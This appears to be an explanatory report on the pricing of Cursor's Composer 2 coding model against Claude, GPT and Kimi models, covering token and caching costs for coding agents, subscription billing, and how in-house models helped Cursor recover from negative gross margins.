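# Composer 2's price and why Cursor built its own coding models

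## Cursor, its model suppliers and how model use is billed

Composer 2 is an AI model that writes and edits software. Cursor, a San Francisco company best known for a code editor of the same name, released it on 19 March 2026 at a tenth of the list price of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model from the AI company Anthropic. At the time, Cursor was buying models from Anthropic and OpenAI for its users, and both suppliers also sold their own coding tools to the same programmers.

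Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger founded Cursor, legally named Anysphere, in 2022 while at MIT. The company released its first AI coding assistant in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026). The editor is a modified copy of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor. The Next Web's *Cursor is raising $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation* (2026) reports that Cursor added features that complete code as the programmer types, propose changes across several files, run tests and try again when they fail. A programmer can also describe a whole task in plain English and review the result.

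Cursor was a large business by the time it released Composer 2. Bloomberg reported more than one million daily users and around 50,000 business customers, and The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2, a code-only model* repeats both figures. SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026) attributes the daily figure to Cursor itself. A month later, The Next Web reported over two million users in total, more than a million of them paying, and annualised revenue of $2 billion in February 2026, up from $100 million in January 2025. SpaceX has owned Cursor since 14 August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

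Most of the models that Cursor's users could choose from came from other companies. In spring 2026, Cursor's documentation listed 34 models, counting variants separately: fourteen from OpenAI, nine from Anthropic, five from Google, three from Cursor itself, two from xAI (the developer of Grok) and one from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both competed with Cursor, supplied two thirds of the entries, though the list doesn't show how much each model was used.

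### Agents, harnesses and open weights

Early AI coding tools finished the line a programmer was typing, and later ones answered questions in a chat window. A coding agent is a model that works through a programming task in many steps, reading files, editing code and running commands. Given a bug report, it might search the code for the error message, open the file where the message occurs, change a few lines, run the tests, read the failure and change the lines again.

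The model can only produce text, so other software, called the harness, has to carry out these actions. The harness gives the model its instructions and a set of tools, runs the tools the model calls, and returns the results. Composer 2's tools are few and general. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model can read and edit files, run shell commands, search the code by exact text or by meaning, and search the web. Cursor trained the model in the same harness that its users run, so that it would learn with the tools it would later have.

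A harness can work with several models and stay in use after any one of them is replaced. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), SpaceX also put its own terminal-based coding tool on Cursor's harness after the renaming, and that tool now supports models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that others can run it or train it further under its licence. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the parameters of Claude and the GPT models on Cursor's list, and sell only the use of these models. A base model is a trained model used as the starting point for further training. Composer 2's base model is Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI that Cursor also offered under the Kimi name.

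### Why an agent's bill is mostly input

AI companies charge for their models by the token, a unit of text that is either a short word or a piece of a longer one. They quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input, the text a customer sends to the model, and output, the text the model produces. Output costs more than input, and for both Composer 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 it costs five times as much.

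Companies divide text into tokens differently. According to a footnote in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2*, Anthropic's tokens are about 15% smaller than those of Composer and the GPT models. The same file therefore uses more tokens with Claude, and would cost more to process at the same price per million tokens.

An agent's input grows with each step it takes. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to send everything the model needs to know about the task with every call. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes the model as choosing each action based on the task prompt, all its earlier actions and the results its tools returned. The prompt is long even before the first action, because it contains the system message, the tool specifications, information about recent files, the user's earlier messages and the current task.

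So the harness sends the first file the agent opened again at the second step, the third and the fortieth. If the prompt is P tokens long, and each step adds d tokens of actions and results, then a task of T steps needs

T × P + d × T(T − 1)/2

tokens of input in all. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps.

In a hypothetical but plausible task, a model starts with a 10,000-token prompt and takes 50 steps, writing 300 tokens and receiving 1,200 from its tools at each step. Because each step resends all the earlier text as input, the task uses about 2.34 million input tokens, more than 150 times its 15,000 output tokens. Even if output tokens are priced five times as high, they make up only 3% of the bill. Doubling the number of steps to 100 would raise the input to 8.4 million tokens, 3.6 times as much.

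Nearly all of that input is repetition, which model companies discount. The provider stores the processed form of text it has already read, and when the next request begins with the same text, it charges a lower rate for that part. This part is called cached input, or often "cache read" on price lists. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* page, which lists each supplier's rates, puts cache reads for Claude Opus 4.6 at a tenth of the ordinary input price. Anthropic also charges a quarter more than the input price to store the text, while several other suppliers have no separate charge for storing it.

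At those rates, the 50-step task costs about a sixth of what it would cost without caching. Repeated text still accounts for more than half of the bill, and output's share rises to 19%. The discount on cached input can therefore affect a coding agent's cost as much as the headline input price, which announcements usually present first.

Input makes up most of the tokens, but its share of the bill depends on how much the model writes. Many current models reason at length before they act, and providers bill that reasoning as output. If the model in the example wrote 1,500 tokens at each step instead of 300, and the harness left the extra reasoning out of later requests, output would make up slightly more than half of the bill with caching. At a given price per token, a model that writes less therefore costs its user less at each step.

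A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. SiliconANGLE reports that Composer 2's limit is 200,000 tokens. The agent in the example would exceed that after 127 steps. Cursor says Composer 2 can solve tasks that need hundreds of actions, so long tasks require shortening the history along the way.

### Paying by the token and paying by the month

A company building a product on someone else's model usually reaches it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider counts the tokens in each request and charges for them at its list price or a negotiated price, so twice as many tokens cost twice as much.

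A subscription is a flat monthly fee for use up to some limit. The user knows the cost in advance, and the seller bears the risk that a heavy user will consume more than the fee covers. Cursor bought tokens from its suppliers through their APIs and sold monthly subscriptions to programmers.

Until June 2025, Cursor's plans counted requests rather than tokens. Subscribers had 500 requests a month for outside models, and a request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two. This kind of limit works tolerably when requests cost roughly the same, but they no longer did once agents could work for many steps after a single instruction. *Cursor: Clarifying Our Pricing*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes Cursor's explanation that the hardest requests cost "an order of magnitude more than simple ones". On 16 June 2025, Cursor changed the limit on its $20 Pro plan from a number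 of requests to an amount of computing, and added a $200 plan with twenty times the usage. Willison noted that the change confused a lot of people.

The plans kept their flat fee, but the usage allowance it included now followed the suppliers' token prices. When Composer 2 came out, Cursor gave subscribers on individual plans a separate allowance for its own Composer models, with what it called "generous usage included". Many of them probably never paid Composer 2's list price directly, because they would have had to use up that allowance first.

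By November 2026 Cursor's billing separated its own models from outside models more sharply. Under the terms in *Models & Pricing*, a new subscriber's monthly fee buys a weekly pool of usage that covers only Cursor's own models. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google require a plan of at least $30 a month, and the user pays API list price for every request from prepaid credit. Business customers pay a further $0.25 per million tokens on most outside models, counting input, output and cached tokens. People on older plans keep two monthly allowances, one for Cursor's models and one for outside models.

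### The Composer models

Cursor had trained models before Composer. Its Tab feature, which predicts a programmer's next edit, ran on one, and the company tried out a fast prototype agent under the code name Cheetah, as it recounts in *Composer: Building a fast frontier model with RL*. The Composer line is its series of models for agents:

- Composer 1, 29 October 2025. Cursor released it together with version 2.0 of the editor and stressed its speed. Willison (2025), in *Composer*, found no way to call the model directly through an API.
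- Composer 1.5, February 2026, by VentureBeat's dating. This version adjusts how long it reasons to the difficulty of the problem. It also summarises its own earlier work when the context grows too long, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*.
- Composer 2, 19 March 2026. It was the first Composer for which Cursor did continued pretraining, which here means training the base model further on large amounts of text, mostly code, before teaching it to act as an agent.
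- Composer 2.5, 18 May 2026. Cursor kept Kimi K2.5 as the base and expanded the later stage of training, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did, as ChatAI's *Cursor Unveils Composer 2.5 as AI Coding Tool Race Heats Up* (2026) reports.

Composer 2.5 is still available only in Cursor's own apps and through its developer kit, according to the *Composer* product page. By November 2026 it was the only Composer model left on the company's price list.

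## What Composer 2 costs beside Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4

Cursor sold Composer 2 in two versions. The standard version cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. The default was a faster version that cost three times as much and that Cursor said was just as intelligent. The table compares both versions with Composer 1.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 (a leading OpenAI model at the time) and Kimi K2.5, Composer 2's base model.

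List prices around the March 2026 release, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 |
| Composer 2 Fast (default) | $1.50 | $0.35 | $7.50 |
| Composer 1.5 | $3.50 | $0.35 | $17.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.60 | $0.10 | $3.00 |

Cursor's announcement doesn't list prices for cached input, and the Composer figures in that column come from VentureBeat. The GPT-5.4 prices come from the *GPT-5.4* page of OpenAI's developer documentation. The Kimi K2.5 prices are what Moonshot AI charges when it runs the model itself.

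Composer 2's output price is $2.50, according to Cursor's announcement and its changelog entry, *Composer 2*. The summary box at the top of The Decoder's article on the release mistakenly gives $1.50, although the article's text and price table both give $2.50. The error probably comes from the fast version's input price, which is $1.50.

When a single prompt to GPT-5.4 exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price to $5 and raises the output price by half to $22.50 for the whole session. This surcharge matters little for the comparison, because Composer 2 can take in only 200,000 tokens at once. Opus 4.6 has no such surcharge up to a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*.

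### The default is three times cheaper than Opus, not ten

Standard Composer 2 cost a tenth as much as Opus 4.6 for both input and output. It cost a fifth as much as GPT-5.4 for input and a sixth as much for output. These ratios made the release newsworthy, but they apply only to the standard version, which users had to select themselves.

Opus 4.6 cost 3.3 times as much as the fast version. GPT-5.4 cost 1.7 times as much for input and twice as much for output, but less for cached input, at $0.25 compared with $0.35 for the fast version.

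Cursor compared the fast version with other companies' fast models, and it had a better case there. GPT-5.4's fast mode doubles the model's price for a 15% gain in speed, according to Cursor's *Models & Pricing*. That makes it $5 and $30, or 3.3 to 4 times the price of Composer 2 Fast. The ratio is a fair one for someone who wanted quick answers, but people who left the setting alone were also paying for speed, even if they had never thought about it.

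### One session, with and without caching

Suppose a programmer's session with an agent uses 2 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. With standard Composer 2 and no caching, the input costs 2 × $0.50 = $1.00 and the output costs 0.05 × $2.50 = $0.125, for a total of about $1.13. The first column of the next table shows the same calculation for the other models.

Using the mistaken output price of $1.50 would lower the cost of the Composer 2 session from $1.13 to $1.08, or by less than 5%, because most of the bill is for input.

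The second column assumes that 95% of the input is cached, close to the 96% in the earlier 50-step task. The remaining 100,000 tokens are new text, which costs the ordinary input price with every model except Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic charges $6.25 per million tokens to read new text and store it for reuse.

| Model | Nothing cached | 95% of input cached |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | $1.13 | $0.56 |
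| Composer 2 Fast (default) | $3.38 | $1.19 |
| Composer 1.5 | $7.88 | $1.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $11.25 | $2.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | $5.75 | $1.48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $1.35 | $0.40 |

With caching, Opus costs about 5 times as much as Composer 2, down from 10 times, and GPT-5.4 costs 2.7 times as much, down from 5. Opus costs 2.4 times as much as Composer 2 Fast, the default version, which is only about 20% cheaper than GPT-5.4. The gap with GPT-5.4 closes when the model writes less. The 50-step task, with 15,000 output tokens, costs $1.03 with Composer 2 Fast and $1.00 with GPT-5.4.

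This is because Cursor discounted repeated text much less than its suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, did. They charged a tenth of their input price for it, while Cursor charged two fifths for standard Composer 2 and a little under a quarter for the fast version. Repeated text therefore makes up two thirds of the cached Composer 2 bill, compared with one third of the Opus bill.

The price cut from Composer 1.5 is also smaller when cached input is included. VentureBeat put the cut at 86% for the standard version and 57% for the fast one, which is right for input and output. But the price of cached input fell by only 43% for the standard version and did not fall at all for the fast one. In the cached session, a user saves 71% by switching to standard Composer 2 and 37% by accepting the fast default.

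Real sessions probably fall between the two columns. Anthropic stores text for five minutes by default, so a programmer who spends longer than that reviewing a change may have to pay again for the whole history. Anthropic also offers one-hour storage at twice the input price.

### Adjusting for token size

The sums so far assume that every company's tokens hold the same amount of text. Cursor estimated that Anthropic's hold 15% less, so the same text takes about 18% more tokens with Claude (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). This raises the price of the uncached Opus session from $11.25 to about $13.20, which makes Opus almost 12 times as expensive as standard Composer 2, or about 6 times with caching. The GPT-5.4 figures need no correction.

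Cursor made this correction only in a chart comparing the fast version's speed and output price with those of other models, where it scaled the output prices of all the non-Anthropic models by the same 15%. Its headline prices are uncorrected, so they slightly understate how much more Opus costs for a given amount of text. Caching has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Models also use different numbers of tokens to finish a job, which a price list doesn't show.

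### What subscribers paid

When Composer 2 came out, the flat fee on individual plans included two separate allowances.

One allowance covered models that the user picked from other companies. At API prices, it was worth $20 a month on the $20 Pro plan, $70 on the $60 Pro+ plan and $400 on the $200 Ultra plan, according to *Auto+Composer is there a difference in those plan*, a thread on Cursor's user forum. The other allowance covered Composer and Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model for each request and charges a flat rate whichever it picks. Cursor's staff said in the thread that this allowance grew with the price of the plan, but would not say by how much. One heavy user of Composer 2 found this too vague to justify moving up to Pro+, and thought it safer to keep several Pro accounts.

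Few of these subscribers would have paid Composer 2's list price directly, but it determined how fast they used up their allowance. Auto cost $1.25 for input and $6 for output, which put it between the two versions of Composer 2. A Cursor employee told a forum user that the allowance would last longer with standard Composer 2 than with Auto, but would run out slightly sooner with the fast version.

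Suppose a plan costs F dollars a month, and its Composer allowance is worth B dollars at list prices. A subscriber who uses all of it pays an effective price of

list price × F / B

per token. Cursor published the list price and F, but not B. It also controlled both the list price and B, so it could have halved the two together and left every subscriber with exactly as many tokens as before. It had no such freedom with Claude or GPT models, since it owed the supplier money for every token a subscriber used. Inside Cursor's own subscriptions, then, the Composer list price was partly an accounting rate: it set how much of an allowance a request consumed, and Cursor decided how big the allowance was.

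This makes the cut from Composer 1.5 harder to interpret. Cursor's documentation already included the line "Your effective per-token cost is lower than the listed price" about that model, as a staff member pointed out in another forum thread, *How do the Auto / Cursor 1.5 tokens work?* In the same reply, the staff member described the Composer allowance as much larger than the one for outside models. Team and Enterprise customers paid the list price for Composer 1.5, so a price seven times lower was a real saving for them. An individual subscriber got seven times as many tokens only if Cursor left the allowance the same size, which nobody outside the company could check.

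In a one-day promotion in May 2026, Cursor counted use of Composer 2.5, the next version, at a tenth of the normal rate without changing the list price. A staff member explained in Cursor's *10x Usage on Composer 2.5 Today Only* that work that normally used 10% of the allowance would use 1%.

The only estimate of B comes from one programmer's blog post, CodeJam's *How much is Composer 2.5 subsidized in Cursor?* (2026). After a month of mostly standard Composer 2.5 on the $20 Pro plan, CodeJam valued the included use at about ten times the fee, or roughly $200 at list prices. That would make the effective price about $0.05 for input and $0.25 for output. CodeJam therefore advises anyone who needs over a tenth more than the included use to buy a second Pro plan instead of paying list price. One person's month is weak evidence, and subscribers who left part of their allowance unused paid more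 per token than this.

Only Cursor sold Composer 2, so the closest comparison is Moonshot AI's price for its base model, Kimi K2.5. Further training doesn't by itself make a model larger, so Composer 2 should have cost about as much to run as Kimi K2.5. Cursor charged 17% less than Moonshot AI for input and output but twice as much for cached input, which makes the cached session about 40% more expensive with Composer 2. Composer 2's low headline price was therefore fairly ordinary for a model of its size. Opus 4.6 already cost more than 8 times as much as Kimi K2.5 before Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further.

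### Composer 2.5 and the rivals' later prices

When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it kept the standard version's price and doubled the fast version's, to $3 for input and $15 for output. The fast version was still the default, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor's documentation page, *Composer 2.5*, lists the fast version's cached-input price as $0.50, up from $0.35. Anthropic charged the same for cached input with Opus 4.7, its Opus model at the time.

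The session with 95% of its input cached costs $2.00 with the default version of Composer 2.5, which is 68% more than with the default version of Composer 2 and slightly more than with Composer 1.5. The same session costs $2.83 with Opus 4.7, which has the same prices as Opus 4.6. A user on the default settings was therefore saving less than a third by then, before any correction for token size. Cursor again compared the fast version with other companies' fast modes, where the gap was very wide because Opus 4.7's fast mode cost $30 and $150.

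Cursor hasn't changed either price since, and still listed both after it became Grok Build. Its rivals have cut theirs. The prices below are from Cursor's list in late November 2026, except the two GPT models' prices, which are from OpenAI's October list. The last column again shows the cost of the session with 95% of its input cached, including any charges for storing text.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Session |
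|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $0.56 |
| Composer 2.5 Fast (default) | $3.00 | $0.50 | $15.00 | $2.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $1.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.94 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.06 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.06 |

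Based on input and output prices, Anthropic's current Opus model, Opus 5.5, still costs 8 times as much as standard Composer 2.5, and GPT-6.1 Sol costs 4 times as much. In the cached session, they cost only 3.4 and 1.7 times as much. OpenAI's price card for ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of its chatbot, lists the same rates for the newer GPT-6.2 Sol as for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Much of this narrowing comes from cheaper cached input. Anthropic and OpenAI now charge a twentieth of the input price for it on several models, down from a tenth. Cached input costs the same with Opus 5.5 as with standard Composer 2.5, and half as much with GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic estimates that typical work costs 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, although the list price is 20% lower. In the session priced here, the saving is a third.

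With equal token counts, the default version of Composer 2.5 now costs slightly more than Opus 5.5 in this session, but for the same text it would be 10% to 33% cheaper because Opus uses more tokens. Anthropic says Opus models from 4.7 onwards may need up to 35% more tokens than earlier ones for the same text. Together with the 15% that Cursor had already estimated, this puts the Opus 5.5 session between $2.20 and $3.00.

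Composer 2.5 is no longer especially cheap among low-priced models. Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the small models from Anthropic and OpenAI, cost a fifth as much for input and output, and about a tenth as much in the cached session. Haiku's price applies only to requests of up to 100,000 input tokens. Above that, input and output cost $0.50 and $2.50, the same as Composer 2.5, though cached input still costs $0.05. These prices are recent. OpenAI charged $1 and $6 for an earlier small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, until it cut them by 80% at the end of July, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on its developer forum.

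Cursor's billing rules shift the comparison back in favor of its own models for some customers. Business customers pay a fee of $0.25 per million tokens on outside models, which adds $0.51 to the session with Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. That is more than half of what the session costs with Sonnet 5.5 before the fee. Cursor exempts outside models whose cached input costs less than $0.10 per million tokens, including Haiku 5.5. Subscribers to the new $8 Plus plan can use only Cursor's own models, without the fast setting.

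## Why reselling other companies' models lost money

When a subscriber chose Claude or a GPT model in Cursor, Cursor had to pay Anthropic or OpenAI for its use. Semafor's *spacex wins big with cursor* describes Cursor as one of Anthropic's biggest customers, which in many industries would have earned it a discount. But according to Futurum Group's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both*, an analyst firm's commentary on the sale to SpaceX, Cursor paid both companies open-market rates. The contracts are private, so the calculations below assume that Cursor paid list price. If it got a discount, it did better than these calculations suggest.

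### A flat fee against a metered bill

Suppose a subscriber pays F dollars a month and runs n agent sessions, each of which costs Cursor c dollars in supplier charges. Before any other expense, Cursor keeps

F − n × c

and nothing in the fee grows with n.

The session in the price comparison, with 95% of its input cached, cost $2.83 with Claude Opus 4.6. With c at $2.83, a $20 monthly fee covers seven sessions. A subscriber who runs three sessions a month leaves Cursor with $11.51. One who runs three every working day, or about 60 a month, costs Cursor $170, which is $150 more than the fee. Cursor needs about thirteen of the lighter users to cover that loss.

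A flat-fee subscription, like a gym membership, relies on light users to pay for heavy ones. But a gym member can only be in one place at a time, while a programmer can start several agents and leave them running. A flat fee also appeals most to people who expect to use the product heavily.

Software companies can usually ignore this problem because serving one more customer costs them very little. Gross margin is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, as a share of revenue. *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025) notes that it is routinely 70% to 80% for subscription software. Cursor's gross margin would be negative if its supplier bills and other direct costs exceeded its customers' fees.

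### The change of plan in 2025

Until 16 June 2025, Cursor's $20 Pro plan included 500 fast requests, after which subscribers could make unlimited slow ones.

This was close to sustainable for a typical user. At API prices, $20 buys about 225 requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, 550 to Gemini or 650 to GPT-4.1, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Addresses Pricing Confusion With Apology, Refunds, and New Transparency Measures*. A typical Sonnet request cost about 9 cents. The old plan allowed 250 fast Sonnet requests, because each counted as two, and these would have cost Cursor about $22.

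According to an explanation from Cursor that Willison quotes, most users' costs had stayed fairly constant, and the problem was the users whose costs had not. If each of those 250 requests had cost ten times as much, the bill would have been $222 before any slow requests.

Cursor (2025) described the new Pro plan as including $20 of frontier-model usage a month at API prices, plus unlimited use of Tab and Auto. Subscribers who picked their own models now had to pay for any usage beyond the $20, which Cursor offered at cost.

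Many of them learned this from their bills. FinTech Weekly's *Cursor Faces Backlash Over Pro Plan Pricing Shift* describes surprise charges and many complaints. Cursor reworded its announcement and pricing page on 30 June, and on 4 July Michael Truell, the chief executive, apologised in a blog post. The company offered a full refund to anyone it had unexpectedly charged between 16 June and 4 July. It had not changed its team plans.

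Cursor apologised for explaining the change badly but kept the change. On the forum thread *Clarifying Cursor Pro Pricing*, a customer who had paid for a year in advance called the result "a really bad deal", because $20 of API usage had replaced 500 fast requests and unlimited slow ones. The customer had a point, since someone who used to make a couple of thousand slow requests a month had lost most of what the fee used to buy. But Cursor had probably been losing money on those requests.

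The change capped Cursor's losses on models that subscribers chose themselves, but it did little to create a profit. At list price, a Pro subscriber who used the whole allowance paid $20 and cost Cursor $20, and Cursor earned nothing on further usage that it sold at cost. With the $70 and $400 allowances of spring 2026, full use meant a gross margin of −17% on the $60 plan and −100% on the $200 plan. Cursor could make money on outside models only from subscribers who left part of their allowance unused, and few programmers buy a $200 plan expecting to do that.

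Cursor could not easily charge more for the extra usage, because programmers could buy the same models directly from the suppliers, which were also selling their own subsidised subscriptions. For the time being, Cursor still offered unlimited use of Auto, but in that mode it chose the model and could pick a cheap one.

### Reported margins from August 2025 to June 2026

Five weeks after the apology, Cursor was still losing money on its product. Dotan reported on 10 August 2025, citing sources familiar with the figures, that gross margins were negative overall and varied from week to week. The biggest losses came from individual developers who used their subscriptions very heavily, which left Cursor with large bills from Anthropic.

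The company was in no immediate danger of running out of money. Dotan said it had about $1 billion in cash, around 150 employees and a monthly cash burn in single digits, presumably in millions of dollars. By then annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) was above $500 million, or more than $42 million a month. If the burn was under $10 million, it was less than a quarter of monthly revenue, even with salaries included. Yearly subscriptions paid in advance may have made the cash position look better than the underlying business.

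*The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin*, a late April 2026 column in The Information, gives the only exact figure for Cursor's gross margin: −23% for the quarter ending in January 2026. This means Cursor had $123 of direct costs for every $100 of revenue. The column adds that the margin had "only recently turned positive".

The Next Web reports that Cursor's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion in November 2025 to $2 billion in February 2026, so revenue in that quarter was probably between $250 million and $500 million. That would put the gross loss at roughly $58 million to $115 million, before salaries, marketing or the cost of training models.

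When gross margin is negative, each new sale adds to the loss, so growth alone doesn't fix the problem. Cursor's annualised revenue had reached $2.7 billion by March 2026, according to The Information. At that revenue, a gross margin of −23% would mean a loss of about $620 million a year.

By mid-April, Cursor had reached "slight gross margin profitability," according to people familiar with the company cited in TechCrunch's *Cursor in talks to raise $2B+ at $50B valuation*. The article reported that Cursor made money on sales to large enterprises but still lost money on individual developers' accounts. The claim about individual accounts came from a single source, according to a summary of the article by Tech & Business.

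Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, a note from the research firm Sacra written after the June 2026 purchase agreement, gives Cursor's gross margin as about −20% without stating the period or a source. The figure appears to repeat an older number. Sacra's own company profile contradicts it, giving Cursor a slightly positive gross margin as of April.

The simplest explanation is that Asplund rounded the figure for the quarter ending in January and treated it as still current. Dates are unreliable elsewhere in the note, which gives annualised revenue as $4 billion "in 2025" and then as $1.2 billion at the end of that year. Alternatively, the margin may have fallen again in the spring, or Sacra may have counted costs that Cursor left out. Most likely, the margin was well below zero until at least January and close to zero by April.

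Even the "slightly positive" margin may depend on how Cursor classifies its costs. Some AI startups record part of what they spend on running models as marketing, and The Information gives Cursor as an example. This is easiest to justify for free users, whom a company serves in the hope that they will pay later. If a company with revenue of 100 and model costs of 123 moves 25 of those costs to marketing, its gross margin rises from −23% to +2%, but it loses as much money as before.

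SpaceX's *臨時報告書* (2026), an extraordinary report filed in Japan on 30 June, has headings for Cursor's sales, operating profit and net profit over the previous three years, but SpaceX withheld all the figures because Cursor hadn't agreed to their release.

The purchase closed on 14 August, so SpaceX's third quarter included about seven weeks of Cursor's results. Revenue in SpaceX's AI segment rose from $2.56 billion to $7.56 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), but that segment also includes computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google. At the $4 billion annual rate that Asplund gives, Cursor would have brought in a little over $500 million in seven weeks, or about a tenth of the increase. So neither the segment's growth nor SpaceX's first operating profit as a public company is evidence that Cursor itself had become profitable.

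OpenAI estimated from its spring business with Cursor that it would earn more than $1 billion a year from the company, according to a news digest on the jobs site Simplify. That would put Cursor's spending on this one supplier at over a third of its annualised revenue in March and a quarter of the figure Asplund gives for June. If the estimate is right, Cursor was still paying a large part of its revenue to model makers after its margin had recovered.

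### Why enterprise customers were profitable

Large customers paid both a fee per seat and a charge for consumption. Dotan attributes the far better margins on enterprise contracts to this combination, and sources had told him that it was the company's future.

In a simplified version, a business pays a seat fee of S dollars per programmer and also pays for all model usage, U, at cost. Revenue is S + U and the supplier bill is U, so the gross margin is

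S / (S + U)

before Cursor's other direct costs. Cursor's business plan cost $40 per user a month. If that fee included no usage, a programmer who used $20 of outside models would give a margin of 67%, and one who used $160 would give 20%. Heavy use lowers the percentage but never takes away the $40. Under a flat fee of $40 with no limit, the second programmer would cost Cursor $120 more than the fee.

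Actual contracts are more complicated because business plans have included some usage in the seat fee, but customers pay for the supplier's model usage once they exceed that amount. Companies also buy seats for people who seldom open the editor, which helps margins as light subscribers do.

Enterprises made up about 60% of Cursor's revenue by April 2026, according to The Next Web, whereas individual developers had driven its early growth. This shift could raise the overall margin with no change in models or prices. For example, if Cursor made 20% on enterprises and lost 30% on individuals, an increase in enterprises' share of revenue from 40% to 60% would raise the overall margin from −10% to zero. These margins are invented, but they show that a change in customer mix could account for a good part of a 23-point recovery.

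### How much usage had to move to a cheaper model

Cursor's other way out was to replace some of the expensive models with cheaper ones. A small calculation gives the scale of the task.

Set revenue at 100 and suppose that all 123 of direct costs are supplier bills. Cursor now moves a share s of its usage to a model that costs it r times as much as the supplier charged for the same work. The part that stays costs 123 × (1 − s), and the part that moves costs 123 × r × s. As a fraction of revenue, the gross margin is

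1 − 1.23(1 − s + rs).

When no usage moves (s = 0), the formula gives the reported margin of −23%. The margin reaches zero when s × (1 − r) = 0.187. To get there, Cursor would have to move about 21% of usage if the replacement costs a tenth as much (r = 0.1), or about 27% if it costs three tenths as much (r = 0.3).

| Share of usage moved | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −12% | −14% | −17% |
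| 25% | +5% | −1% | −8% |
| 50% | +32% | +20% | +8% |
| 75% | +60% | +42% | +23% |

Cursor could break even by moving 37% of usage to its own model, even if that model cost half the supplier's price. Reaching an ordinary software margin of 75% would be much harder. Cursor would have to move 89% of usage to a model that cost a tenth of the supplier's price. If the model cost three tenths of that price, moving all usage to it would give a margin of only 63%.

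Cursor has not published the real r, which compares what Composer costs Cursor to run with what a supplier charges. Moonshot AI's price for running Kimi K2.5 is a better guide to r than the tenfold gap between the list prices of Composer 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, since Composer 2 should cost about as much to run as Kimi. The session that costs $2.83 with Opus 4.6 and $1.48 with GPT-5.4 costs $0.40 with Kimi. If that price covers Moonshot's costs, and Composer needs as many tokens as the model it replaces, r is at most about 0.14 against Opus and 0.27 against GPT-5.4. Cursor would then have to move between 22% and 26% of usage to Composer.

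In the formula, s is a share of the supplier bill, which can differ a lot from the share of requests. Programmers probably hand easy jobs to a cheap model first and keep the expensive one for hard jobs, which use more tokens. If the requests that move to the cheap model cost half as much as the average request, Cursor has to move 42% of requests to break even at r = 0.1, which is twice the value of s that the formula gives.

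The calculation also treats all direct costs as supplier bills, but part of the 123 must have paid for other things, such as Cursor's own servers. If supplier bills were only 100 of the 123, the break-even shares would rise to 26% and 33%. The starting point already includes some usage of Cursor's own models, because Composer 1 came out on 29 October 2025, just before the quarter with the −23% margin began. The shares in the table are for usage that moved after that.

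The formula works because subscription fees are fixed. When an individual subscriber switches from Claude to Composer, Cursor still receives $20 and its costs fall. A business that pays by the token pays less when it switches, so revenue no longer stays at 100, and Cursor would gain only if it earned more on Composer tokens than on resold ones. A cheap model of its own could therefore help Cursor most on individual accounts, where it was losing money.

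Companies normally count training costs as research and leave them out of gross margin, so replacing a bought model with one built in-house moves part of the expense to another line of the accounts. At March's revenue, a 23-point improvement in gross margin was worth about $620 million a year. If training and maintaining Composer had cost more than that, Cursor would have improved its gross margin but lost more money overall.

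### Composer, Kimi and the other causes of the recovery

TechCrunch's sources credited the improvement to Cursor's own Composer model and to the ability to use less expensive outside models such as Kimi. The Next Web and Sacra give the same two causes. None of them says how much each contributed, and the formula can't show this either, because it gives the same result for any replacement with the same r. At Moonshot's prices, even an unmodified Kimi model would have been cheap enough to bring the margin to zero if enough programmers were willing to use it. Composer's particular contribution may have been to make more of them willing, which depends on how good it was.

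Customer mix, bookkeeping, gradual cuts to what individual plans included, and a supplier discount could each account for several more points, though there is no direct evidence for the discount.

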